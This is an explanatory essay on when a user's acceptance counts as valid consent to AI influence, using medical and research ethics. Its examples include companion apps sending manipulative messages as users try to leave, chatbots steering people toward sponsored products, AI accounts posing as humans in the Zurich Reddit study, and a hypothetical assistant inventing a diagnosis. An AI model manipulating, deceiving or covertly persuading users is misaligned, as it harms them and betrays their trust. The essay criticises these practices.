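# When a user's acceptance counts as consent to being influenced by AI

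## What consent does and what can be mistaken for it

Consent is permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A surgeon who cuts open a patient's abdomen commits assault unless the patient has agreed to the operation. Consent plays this role in medicine, research, sex and commerce, and lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about what it requires.

The question of consent now arises for artificial intelligence because many AI systems influence their users as well as answer them. A shopping assistant can argue for a sponsored product. A companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, can turn an occasional conversation into a nightly habit. Both are examples of behavior shaping, which is influence meant to change what a user believes, wants or habitually does. The companies behind such systems often treat a user's conduct as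 permission, whether the user opted in, did not object or simply kept using the product. Any conduct that a company treats as permission is an acceptance. An acceptance may or may not be valid consent, which is permission that a competent person gives with enough understanding and freedom to make an otherwise wrongful act permissible.

### Consent as permission

In American law, touching someone without consent can be battery even if it does no harm. According to LSU Law, the law school of Louisiana State University, a doctor who forces beneficial care on an unwilling patient commits battery because the touching is unauthorized. Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the classic statement of this principle in a 1914 New York hospital case, writing that each sane adult is entitled to decide "what shall be done with his own body." LSU Law notes that Cardozo required only permission. The requirement that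 the patient also be informed developed over the following decades.

Consent has this effect far beyond hospitals. The legal philosopher Hurd writes in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* that consent "turns trespasses into dinner parties." Millum and Bromwich state the idea more exactly in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*: a person's act A is valid consent to another act X if and only if, by doing A, the person waives a right against X. For example, a patient's signature on a form is valid consent to an appendix removal if, by signing, the patient waives the right not to have the surgeon remove it.

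Under this definition, consent permits only a specific act by a specific party. A patient who lets a doctor draw blood has not agreed to let anyone else draw it, or to let the doctor hug them. And consent is needed only when an act would otherwise violate a right. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, treat persuasion by compelling reasons as a permissible way to affect someone's decision that violates no right. If that is correct, an AI system that changes a user's mind with a good and honest argument may not need permission, in which case the user's acceptance hardly matters.

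### The sign and its validity

People give consent by speaking, signing, nodding or sometimes keeping still. But these acts do not always change what others are permitted to do. Millum, writing about coercion, describes a surgeon who forces a patient at gunpoint to agree to a procedure. The surgeon still has no permission to perform it, even though the patient has given a sign of consent.

Philosophers disagree about what creates the permission when someone consents. *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) describes two views. On the mental-state view, a person gives permission by forming the right attitude, and words only tell the other party about it. On the behavioral view, the outward act is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* finds that medical practice seems to need both an expression of agreement and some comprehension and willingness behind it. A company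 that relies on usage logs as evidence of consent has a problem on either view. Opening an app shows that the user wants the app, but a user can want an app without being willing to let it change their habits. Opening it also doesn't ordinarily communicate permission for that change.

Whether consent is valid is also a separate question from whether the person who relied on it is to blame. Millum and Bromwich describe a patient, Vincent, who agrees to a muscle biopsy while picturing an ordinary hypodermic needle. The needle is much wider, and he would have refused if he had known. The consent form described it accurately and the doctor had no reason to suspect his mistake, so she plausibly did nothing wrong by going ahead, even if his consent was not valid. A company can't use this defense if its own tests show that few users notice a persuasion feature, because those tests give it reason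 to suspect a similar mistake.

Most accounts of validity come down to three conditions.

Competence is the ability to make a particular decision. DeGrazia and Millum defend the view that it varies with the task. For example, a person in the United Kingdom can consent to sex at sixteen but cannot vote until eighteen. Everyone above the threshold for a decision has the same right to make it, even badly. In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum include among a competent person's rights the power to alter the claims she holds against others. She uses that power when she gives consent. A fourteen-year-old may well be competent to pick a chatbot's voice but not to accept months of emotional influence from it. Such cases are common because adolescents make up a large share of companion-app users.

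There is more disagreement about how much understanding the second condition requires. By Millum and Bromwich's unusually low standard, a person needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party proposes to do. Even by this standard, a user who doesn't know that leaving a switch alone will count as a yes fails the first two requirements, and a user who mistakes a sales pitch for neutral advice arguably fails the third.

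The remaining condition, voluntariness, is freedom from control by others. A threat like the surgeon's gun removes it. People have long disagreed about whether a coercive offer (one that improves a person's position but leaves no acceptable alternative) or an undue inducement (a reward said to spoil judgment) also removes it.

### Authorization, rules and fairness

"Informed consent" has two meanings that are easily confused. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish them in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their history of the doctrine. In the first sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorization, in which a patient or research subject, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorizes a professional to do something. Someone who authorizes an act intentionally takes on some responsibility for it and gives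 another person the authority to carry it out. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has assented to it but has not authorized it, and Faden and Beauchamp think that patients often submit to doctors in the same way.

In the second sense, informed consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Consent can meet either sense without meeting the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who gives a kidney to her injured twin after long discussion and years of thought, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorized the operation, but her consent is legally ineffective. For the opposite case, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even when the actual patient did not.

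A ticked box under an app's terms of service is consent in the institutional sense. Faden and Beauchamp hold that autonomous authorization should be the moral benchmark for the rules that govern institutional consent, and that anyone who defends a departure from it bears the burden of proof. In their view, one set of rules is better than another, other things equal, if it yields more real authorizations, fewer false positives (recorded consents that nobody autonomously gave) and fewer false negatives (real authorizations that the rules fail to recognize).

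Suppose an app with 1,000 users has a persuasion feature that is on by default. Of the 950 users who leave it on, only 200 know about it and mean to allow it. If the company records all 950 as consenting, 750 of those records are false positives. If the company instead asks a plain question on a separate screen, 260 users say yes, and 220 of them understand and mean it, which leaves 40 false positives. Ten more users give a clear yes in the chat window, but the company's records miss it, so there are ten false negatives where the default had none. The question therefore records 20 more real authorizations and produces 710 fewer false positives, but it adds ten false negatives. Someone still has to judge whether those ten matter more than the 710, though it is hard to see how they could.

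Faden and Beauchamp limited their analysis to medicine and research but granted that one could broaden the concept to any substantially autonomous authorization. Applying the concept to AI products is therefore a natural extension.

The main rival account starts from the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief of many clinical trial participants that the study's procedures are treatment chosen for their personal benefit. If valid consent requires substantial understanding, these participants' consent is invalid and a considerable part of clinical research is unethical. Few defenders of the requirement accept that conclusion in practice. Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, took this as a reason to change the theory of consent.

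PRIM&R's *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, an essay by the director of an association for research-ethics professionals, recounts the two cases on which Miller and Wertheimer base their argument. In one, a trial randomly assigns depressed patients to either of two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits. The investigators explain this clearly, but some patients still believe that a doctor will pick the better drug for them. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful and unfair to these patients to disregard their agreement. In the other trial, some patients will receive a placebo, and the same mistake does invalidate consent because it hides a serious possible disadvantage. Fairness therefore requires participants to understand more when the risk to them is greater, while fairness to investigators limits how much they can be required to check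 that understanding in a low-risk study. "Autonomy is not the decisive consideration in the validity of consent," they conclude. In their view, validity depends on whether the other party has treated the person fairly and may fairly act on the agreement.

The director of PRIM&R disagreed. She held that, however small the risk, people should always understand that they are in research and that its purpose is to produce general knowledge, not to care for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem for accounts that consider only the conduct of the person seeking consent. If a doctor gives an excellent explanation and then discovers that the patient has misunderstood a crucial risk, the doctor seems to have a duty to try again, even though nobody has deceived or exploited the patient.

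The two accounts disagree about AI products less often than one might expect. Suppose a language-learning app tells new users, in one plain sentence, that it will time its reminders to build a daily habit. A user taps past the sentence and enjoys the lessons. She has not authorized anything in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, but on Miller and Wertheimer's account her acceptance probably counts as consent, because the company made an honest effort to tell her, the risk is small and she wants the habit. If the reminders instead serve to keep her paying after she has stopped learning, her misunderstanding hides a real disadvantage, much as it did in the placebo trial, and neither account supports the company.

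Popular opinion does not settle the matter. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) found that people doubt consent from someone who lacks the capacity for autonomous decisions, but not from someone who has the capacity and fails to use it. This is closer to Miller and Wertheimer's view. But Sommers also found, in *Commonsense Consent* (2016, revised 2020), that most laypeople think consent is compatible with fraud, which hardly any theorist accepts. A survey in which users report that they consented is therefore weak evidence that they did.

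### Three kinds of acceptance

Failure to object is the weakest form of acceptance that companies rely on. A company might, for example, treat users as accepting a shopping assistant's persuasion feature because it is on by default and they never turn it off. In two randomized studies with 2,012 participants, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that AI models could steer people toward sponsored products largely without their noticing. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) similarly reports that personalized advice changed what participants did while their ratings of the AI stayed much the same. People do not complain about influence they have not noticed, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that they accept it. Silence can amount to tacit consent, but only where everyone understands it as agreement.

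An opt-in is a much clearer sign of consent than silence. Consider a courier who earns $700 a week through a delivery platform. The platform offers an AI coach that learns when she tends to log off and persuades her to make one more delivery. Couriers who decline the coach lose priority for shifts worth $200 a week. She reads an accurate description of the coach and presses "accept." She was informed and actively agreed, but the penalty for declining leaves doubt about whether she was free to refuse.

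When a company cites continued use of its companion app as consent, some of that use can be a result of the influence that required consent. Continued use seems like the strongest evidence of consent because a person who returns every day for three months has had some ninety chances to stay away. But the app may also be using manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that such apps frequently send emotionally manipulative messages just as users try to leave, and that these messages keep people talking after they meant to stop.

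It is possible to ask properly for consent to influence. In *Choosing how to decide*, Abernethy (2026) proposes that clinicians ask patients near the end of life whether they want more than information to help with a decision, and if so, whether the clinician may challenge their views or recommend a treatment. The clinician discloses any conflict of interest, presents neither answer as the default, attaches no reward or penalty to either, and encourages the patient to speak up at any point if they want to change the arrangement. Each of the AI examples lacks at least one of these features. The shopping assistant uses a default instead of asking, the courier is penalized for saying no, and the companion app hinders the user's attempts to leave. Abernethy's standard is demanding, designed for grave choices and for a clinician who knows the patient well and aims to serve the patient's own values.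 An acceptance could fall somewhat short of it and still count as consent.

### What research ethics can lend

Much of the best thinking about doubtful agreement comes from research ethics, because the people who agree to be studied are often paid, poor, or dependent on those who ask them. Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, call the Belmont Report, written by a national commission in 1979, the foundational ethical document of the American system for protecting research subjects. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* lists information, comprehension and voluntariness as the report's three components of the consent process. These rest on a principle of respect for persons, which, as *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* explains, requires acknowledging people's autonomy and protecting those whose autonomy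 is diminished.

Committees known as institutional review boards apply these ideas to actual offers. In *Paying Research Participants*, Largent and Fernandez Lynch (2017) discuss a French drug trial that put six men in hospital in 2016, one of them brain-dead. Each had received €1,900 to stay two weeks, take a drug on ten consecutive days and give at least 40 blood samples. News reports dwelt on the sum as if it showed that something was wrong with the trial. Largent and Fernandez Lynch ask whether the offer was acceptable given what anyone knew when the investigators made it, which is also the right question to ask about an AI product. They find that the regulations barely define coercion or undue inducement and that review boards are confused about both. So research ethics has no settled test, but it does have decades of worked cases and arguments. Largent and Fernandez Lynch also argue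 that paying people to take part in research raises no problems beyond those of paying them for other risky activities. If they are right, the lessons of research ethics about money should carry over to other fields.

The comparison is weak in two places. First, a review board examines a study's risks before anyone enrolls, whereas a consumer AI product usually reaches its users without any such check on how it influences them. This matters especially for Miller and Wertheimer's account, because they accept imperfect understanding only if ethics review and other safeguards are in place. A company that adopts their lower bar without the review omits a condition of their argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the need for robust consent tends to grow when the person seeking it is conflicted and unsupervised. Second, the men in the French trial agreed to two weeks,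 and research participants have a specific right to withdraw at any point. A companion app has no set end date, and what it does after a year may be very different from what its user accepted in the first week.

### The order of questions

Someone deciding whether an acceptance is valid consent can save effort by answering the questions in order, because an early answer sometimes makes the later questions unnecessary.

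1. Does this influence need consent at all, and if it does, what must the user know about it?
2. Is the user competent to make this decision, and did the user do anything that expresses agreement? If there was only silence, did both sides understand silence as a yes?
3. If the user opted in, what income or service would a refusal have cost?
4. Did a reward distort the user's judgment of the risks?
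5. Are the terms fair, and what does it cost to leave?
6. If the user keeps coming back, does that add any evidence of agreement, or does it only show that the influence works?
7. Has the influence changed the person whose agreement the company is relying on?
8. If the acceptance fails, must the company stop, ask again, or make amends?

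## Which influence needs consent, and what the user must be told

Judging whether a user's acceptance counts as consent first requires knowing which kind of influence the company wants to use. Some kinds never required her permission, and others require much more than a general "accept." A user who presses "accept" while installing a budgeting assistant has presumably agreed that it may read her bank balance and give her advice. It is much less clear that she has agreed to let it play on her worries about money until she opens a savings account.

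### Reasons, nudges, manipulation and habits

Suppose the assistant's maker earns a fee each time a user opens an account with a partner bank, and has designed the assistant to get this user to save $200 a month there.

The assistant could simply tell her that at $200 a month she would have $2,400 after a year, enough to replace her failing car. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call this rational persuasion, meaning giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They note that bioethicists, including DeGrazia and Millum, have generally considered it permissible because it respects a person's capacity to reason. Searching her transactions for car repairs is a separate act, and the maker may still need permission for it.

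Rational persuasion can end badly when someone lacks a relevant fact. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a person who, on good advice, gives a child a nutritious meal but can't know that the child is allergic to one ingredient. The saver's case is worse. She owes $3,000 on a credit card at 20 percent interest, and the savings account pays 4 percent. Her deposits would earn about $52 in the first year, while the same payments toward the card would save her about $260. An assistant that has access to the card balance and doesn't mention it is no longer persuading her rationally, even if every sentence it writes is true.

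A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options or changing what they cost. For example, the assistant might show the $2,400 in large type and the monthly payment in small type. In the usual medical example, a doctor can describe an operation as having a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent mortality rate. The descriptions are equivalent, but patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the first. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* defends the position in its title. One reason to accept it is that the doctor has to describe the operation somehow. Requiring permission for every nudge would be unworkable, since every screen has to put something first.

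Whose goals the nudge serves matters more. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while being nudged, and that this itself makes manipulation possible, because a designer can rely on them to guide themselves toward the designer's goals. The large type needs no separate permission if the user came to the assistant for help with saving, but if the type is large because of the maker's fee, she should at least know about the fee.

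Manipulation does need permission, assuming anyone can give it. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative AI output as output likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behavior by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. For example, an AI would be manipulating the saver if it falsely told her that most people her age have six months' salary in the bank. El-Sayed and colleagues report a common view that manipulation is wrong in itself because it fails to respect autonomy, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong. Consent is an obvious candidate for removing this wrong.

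Zardiashvili (2024), in *Power and dignity*, a thesis on online advertising in the European Union, treats secrecy as the defining feature of manipulation. In one example, a teacher wants students to attend in person during a pandemic. Zardiashvili considers it persuasion if the teacher argues for attendance or brings a chocolate cake. If the teacher instead invents a university rule that marks online students absent, this changes how the students see their options but not the options themselves. Zardiashvili calls this manipulation because the teacher has hidden something the students needed in order to choose.

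The two accounts differ on open emotional pressure. Suppose the assistant writes, "You are letting your children down." The user can see what the sentence is for, so on a strict secrecy account it may not be manipulation, but it could still exploit a weakness. A company doesn't have to settle this dispute before deciding whether to ask for her consent, because she has a reason to object to concealment and to exploitation alike. A company also can't avoid the question by describing its whole product as rational. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body.

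Habit-building fits these categories badly. Suppose an assistant sends a message every payday and praises each transfer, and after six months the user moves the money without thinking about it. The accounts above concern what a person knew and how she reasoned when she made a decision, but a habit lets her act without making one. Many people want this kind of help, and El-Sayed and colleagues point to widespread demand for persuasive techniques in weight management and educational coaching. A user who sets up her own payday reminder has already asked for it. The case for seeking her consent is stronger when the maker picks the habit, because the effect lasts beyond any one message and she is unlikely to review it later.

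A company could reply that bakeries and newspapers have always profited from their customers' habits without asking permission. That reply is fair when a habit forms because the bread is good, but it is less convincing when a company tries out timings and rewards on a user until she uses its product without deciding to.

### When influence produces the acceptance

A company that wants a user's permission to influence them may also use influence to get that permission. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has written about this problem in medicine, where doctors can nudge patients into agreeing to a procedure.

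*Nudging People into Consent* (Kiener 2020) criticizes what Kiener calls the majority view, on which a non-persuasive influence spoils consent if and only if it fails one of three conditions. The influence must be easy to resist, so that refusing takes no unusual effort or skill; transparent, so that the person can detect it; and compatible with rationality, so that the person still decides in a reasonably reliable way.

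Kiener offers two cases against this view. In one, Betty has early cervical cancer and refuses surgery, partly because she is prejudiced against her Black doctor. The medical team sends in a nurse, a white man from her religious community, who tells her only to take the evidence seriously and then make up her own mind. She agrees to the surgery because of the evidence. She does not know that the team arranged this influence, she could hardly have resisted it, and it works through her prejudice. All three conditions fail, yet Kiener thinks her consent is valid.

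Alan says in public that everyone has a duty to volunteer for medical research, though he never has. An investigator ambushes him on live television by asking him to join a trial. Alan is an experienced guest who recognizes every trick and could dodge the question, but he is tired and says yes. All three conditions hold, yet Kiener thinks the consent is invalid. This verdict is easier to dispute than the one about Betty. Kiener allows that an agreement like Alan's might be valid outside medicine, where professionals have weaker duties to the people they ask.

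Instead of the three conditions, Kiener proposes that an influence invalidates consent when it undermines the decision through distraction, exclusion or pressure. Roughly, distraction draws attention away from what matters, exclusion keeps the person's own deliberation out of the decision, and pressure makes it harder to say no. Consent remains valid when the influence improves the decision, for instance by correcting a bias or, in special situations, by exploiting one. He later reframed the test as whether the doctor could justify the influence to this particular patient, given what doctors owe their patients.

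The list can be applied fairly easily to a screen on which an AI company asks for permission to persuade. A request that appears in the middle of a payment, as the fourth of five pop-ups, distracts the user. A ten-second countdown beside the request puts her under pressure. Software excludes her if it has tried forty wordings on her and kept the one she accepts without reading. A screen that opens with "Most people skip this paragraph, and it says we earn $60 if you open an account" also makes use of a known habit of readers, but it improves the decision.

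Transparency has a smaller role in Kiener's view than many people expect. De Marco and Douglas reduce that role further in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, where they argue that people can resist a nudge that isn't transparent. For example, a user can ignore a payday message without knowing why it arrived at nine in the morning. The better reason for disclosure is that without it, the user doesn't know what she is permitting.

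### Agreeing to influence that has to stay hidden

Some influence appears to work only if nobody notices it, which suggests that nobody could consent to it. Zardiashvili points out that once people become aware of a hidden influence, they deliberate about it too. For example, a user who knows that the figure for "people your age" is false will ignore it.

But someone can know that an influence is coming without noticing it when it happens. Researchers have relied on this difference for decades. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, proposed telling subjects before they enroll that a study uses deception, and called their agreement "second order consent." Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, developed the idea as "authorized deception."

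Their main example is the balanced placebo design, which separates what a drug does from what people expect it to do. Investigators tell half of the participants that they are getting the drug and the other half that they are getting a placebo, but give some people in each half the drug and others the placebo. Two of the four groups have been lied to. Miller and colleagues hold that participants cannot give fully informed consent to this, since full information would end the deception. But participants can read a form stating that the investigators have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent committee has confirmed that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately, and that someone will explain everything at the end. Explaining afterwards would not be enough on its own. Miller and colleagues compare it to paying damages for negligence, which doesn't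 cancel the infringement of the victim's rights.

The warning might ruin the experiment by making people suspicious. Miller and colleagues found two small tests of this, both on psychology students. In one, experimenters told students to expect painful electric shocks that never came. Students who had been told beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception were as anxious as those who had not, and had similar pulse and breathing. In the other, half of 68 students read a consent form warning that the researchers might deliberately misinform them about the verdict in a rape trial. Their judgments of who was responsible did not differ from those of the unwarned half. Miller and colleagues concede that psychology students tend to expect deception anyway, so the results may not hold for patients or for people using a budgeting app.

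More recent AI research is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the participants knew they were talking to an AI, and their consent form had warned them that some information might be inaccurate. As the title indicates, the persuasion still worked. But every participant saw the warning, so we can't tell how much stronger the effect would have been without it.

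People can also easily overrate how much secrecy adds to AI's influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, though the one-point figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

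The gap seems to exist mainly because the policy often never came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40 percent of the targeted group never had a conversation that touched on the policy. The experiment therefore does not show that announcing an argument makes it work better, but it does suggest that a company with an honest case may lose little by making it openly. A small effect does not remove the need for permission, since a doctor who treats a patient without consent can commit battery without doing any harm.

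*Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* lists several other worries about authorized deception: participants will try to guess which part is false, with unpredictable effects on the results; knowing about the deception may make them anxious; and a committee cannot be sure which details a particular person would object to on ethical or religious grounds. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* offers a partial remedy, which is to tell participants what the deception may be about. A researcher can say that there may be deception about how effective the pills are, and about nothing else.

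For example, Daniel smokes fifteen cigarettes a day and asks an AI assistant to pressure him into quitting over the next thirty days, to exaggerate if that helps, and not to point out when it is exaggerating. His request is better evidence of consent than most clicks on "accept" because he chose both the goal and the means. He also stands to benefit personally, whereas research participants accept deception for the sake of science.

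On day 3 the assistant exaggerates, telling Daniel that the cravings nearly always fade by day 5. On day 8 it brings up his daughter's asthma, which he had mentioned earlier. His consent seems to cover both, the first as exaggeration and the second as pressure, though it would have been better to ask him whether his family was off limits. On day 12 it tells him that his cough is probably early lung disease. He agreed to exaggeration about quitting, not to a false diagnosis, which could send him to a hospital or teach him to disregard a true warning later. On day 15, in the same tone, it urges him to buy a sponsor's nicotine gum at $40 a month, which he never agreed to either. If he buys the gum, Kiener's account gives a reason to doubt the purchase too, because he made it under pressure he had accepted for a different purpose.

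Daniel's arrangement also lacks two of the three safeguards that Miller and colleagues require. He knows about the deception, but no independent committee has reviewed it, and nobody has promised to tell him on day 30 which statements were false. That promise would be easy to add, but it is harder to address the possibility that Daniel may use the same assistant for ordinary medical questions. Miller and colleagues object strongly to deception by anyone who already treats the participant, and criticize a pain study in which the investigator was the regular doctor of the thirteen women taking part. By that standard, Daniel's assistant should keep its exaggerations well away from health advice, or a separate program should do the pressuring. If he begs it to stop on day 12, it is unclear whether his earlier commitment still binds him.

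### How far an acceptance reaches

Daniel's gum shows that consent can be valid and still not cover what someone does with it. Companies often run into this limit because they collect one acceptance at sign-up and then rely on it for years.

Suppose an app's terms state that the company "may personalize content and conduct research to improve the service." A user accepts, and eight months later the company tests whether messages that make her feel lonely will keep her online longer. Her acceptance doesn't meet even Millum and Bromwich's low standard of understanding, because nobody could learn from the clause that the company might try to make her lonely. This is true even if the test counts as both personalization and research, as the company might argue. The clause also concerns a different interest. It covers how the company will handle content and data, whereas the test is an attempt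 to change how she feels.

A company doesn't need to ask again before each message, just as a surgeon doesn't need permission for each stitch. The domain approach from research suggests a workable level of detail for consent, between a single message and the whole service. If a user accepts "We will send you evening reminders meant to build a daily study habit," she has consented to the ninetieth reminder as well as the first, but not to a message saying that her study partner is disappointed in her.

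Facebook's emotional contagion study is the best-known case of a company testing its influence on ordinary users. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, academics, lawyers and politicians criticized the company in 2014 for covertly manipulating thousands of news feeds to see how positive or negative posts from friends affected users' moods. Facebook defended the experiment as an important test of its feed's emotional impact, and later admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way. Whether the results were valuable is a separate question from whether users agreed to take part. Even if all of those users had accepted terms that mentioned research, they would not have learned from that word that the company might try to lower their mood.

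The University of Zurich case is harder because the people involved had asked for persuasion. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the university posted AI-written comments there through accounts that passed as human.

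According to their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the anonymous researchers assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, AI models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. In the third, a model imitated the forum's style after being trained on comments that had won deltas. The software wrote sixteen replies to each post, and an AI judge picked the best one.

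The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analyzed the 478 that nobody had since deleted. Personalized comments won a delta 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent and community-style ones 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for human comments. The exact rates should be read with some caution, because more than half of the posts dropped out and a delta records only what someone was willing to say in public. The one-point difference between personalized and generic comments is well within the margin of error, so the profiling, perhaps the most intrusive part of the design, had no measurable benefit.

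Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers defended their choice of a forum where people ask for arguments against their own views. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. They argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. The university added that the risks were minimal and that the study yielded important insights.

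The point about the setting concerns the scope of the users' consent. The forum's users had accepted persuasion from people, under rules that barred AI-written comments. Moderators found accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers treat a commenter's claim to have lived through something as evidence, and these claims were false. An invitation to argue does not seem to cover false evidence of this kind.

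The claim that disclosure was unfeasible has some merit. The researchers complained that earlier experiments used paid participants who knew they were being observed, and the tenfold gap that Velez and colleagues found suggests that artificial settings can mislead. But the researchers could have disclosed something without disclosing everything. Velez and colleagues studied hidden persuasion among people they had recruited and paid to use a chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which every participant gave informed consent to take part but did not know whether the other party was a human or an AI. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the consent form warned of mild persuasive language and said that it left out some details to keep the results valid. Afterward, participants learned of the AI's hidden incentive and were asked how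 wrong it was. Miller and colleagues would probably want a blunter warning, because telling people that details are missing does not tell them that they may be misled, but participants at least knew that they were in a study.

Research ethics allows some studies without prior consent. In an interview, Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst said she would check that the risk is no greater than in daily life, that no other method can answer the question, and that the knowledge justifies waiving consent. Researchers must also tell people as soon as possible, explain why, and let them withdraw their data. A study inside a community needs permission from whoever looks after that community, as a study in a school needs the school's permission. Hurst thought the false trauma therapist probably disqualified the Zurich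 study as low-risk, though she doubted she would have foreseen it. She would have required the moderators' approval and a debriefing.

Swissinfo reports that the university's ethics committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024 and recommended that the researchers inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules. In their summary, the researchers mention only that the committee approved the study. The university later said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that the researchers were responsible. The researchers issued a "full and deeply felt apology."

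### What people say they want

The available survey evidence gives a company little support for skipping the request for consent on the grounds that most users would welcome its influence. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, who had each described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. AI that influences its users was opposed by 265 of them (18 percent), while only 12 were in favor and 5 had mixed views.

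Among those who raised the subject, about 94 percent were opposed. But 1,218 people did not raise it, and they may have had no view or been thinking of something else. The figure also combines two complaints, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used one category for AI that pushes a position and AI that is biased. Some respondents wanted to make their own decisions, and others wanted a neutral source. Two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately. So the survey can't support the claim that four in five people accept AI influence or that nearly everyone rejects it.

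Respondents often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Someone can reasonably want a neutral assistant on most days and one that pushes them hard while they quit smoking. The company can't tell from an average across users which one a particular person wants at the moment, so it has to ask.

### What a valid request discloses

How much of a request the user must actually take in may depend on the stakes, as Miller and Wertheimer hold. Whatever the stakes, the company should put the following in front of her before she answers:

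- The system will try to change what she believes, wants or habitually does, and in which direction. "Personalized experience" does not convey this.
- Who chose that direction, and who gains from it. In the saver's case this includes the fee, and also the fact that paying off the card would be worth more to her.
- The kinds of influence that the system will use, such as arguments, timed reminders or emotional pressure.
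- Whether it may mislead her. If so, the request names the subjects on which it may do so, promises accuracy on everything else, and says when she will learn what was false.
- What personal information the system will use to influence her, including anything it infers from her past messages.
- That she is dealing with an AI, if she could mistake it for a person.
- The main risks, including likely costs in money and time.
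- How long the permission lasts, and which changes would require a new request.
- What counts as a yes, how to refuse or stop later, and what she would lose by doing so.

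## When silence counts as agreement

Philosophers argued over whether silence shows agreement long before companies began leaving persuasive AI features on by default. They wanted to explain why people who have never sworn allegiance to a government should have to obey it.

Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people can consent to a government tacitly, without saying so. In his view, anyone who owns land in a country consents to its laws, and so does anyone who lodges there for a week or travels on its highways. A company that treats using its app as agreement reasons similarly. But Locke wrote that the obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment," so a landowner who sells the land is free to join another country. Even on this broad view of consent, using an app could give the company permission only while the use lasts, which is a problem if its feature builds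 habits that outlast the session.

In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume replied that staying in a country shows consent only if the person thinks the matter depends on their choice. Most people believe they owe obedience by birth, so they aren't choosing anything by staying. Hume also doubted that they could leave. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on small daily wages is no freer to go than a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can escape the captain's authority only by leaping into the ocean.

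Hume described a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the ocean. Most users of AI products resemble him more in having been asleep than in being trapped. They can safely close a shopping app, but they may well not have known about its persuasion feature when the company switched it on. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. The nearest equivalent in software is someone who picks a shopping assistant after reading that it will argue for sponsored products.

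### Simmons's five conditions

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the political philosopher A. John Simmons argues that Locke's account of tacit consent confuses signs of consent with acts that merely imply it. An act can imply consent by showing that someone would have agreed if asked. But even if a man would have lent his neighbor a ladder, the neighbor has no permission to take it without asking. A company makes Locke's mistake when it argues that users who like its recommendations have consented to persuasion because they would surely have agreed to it.

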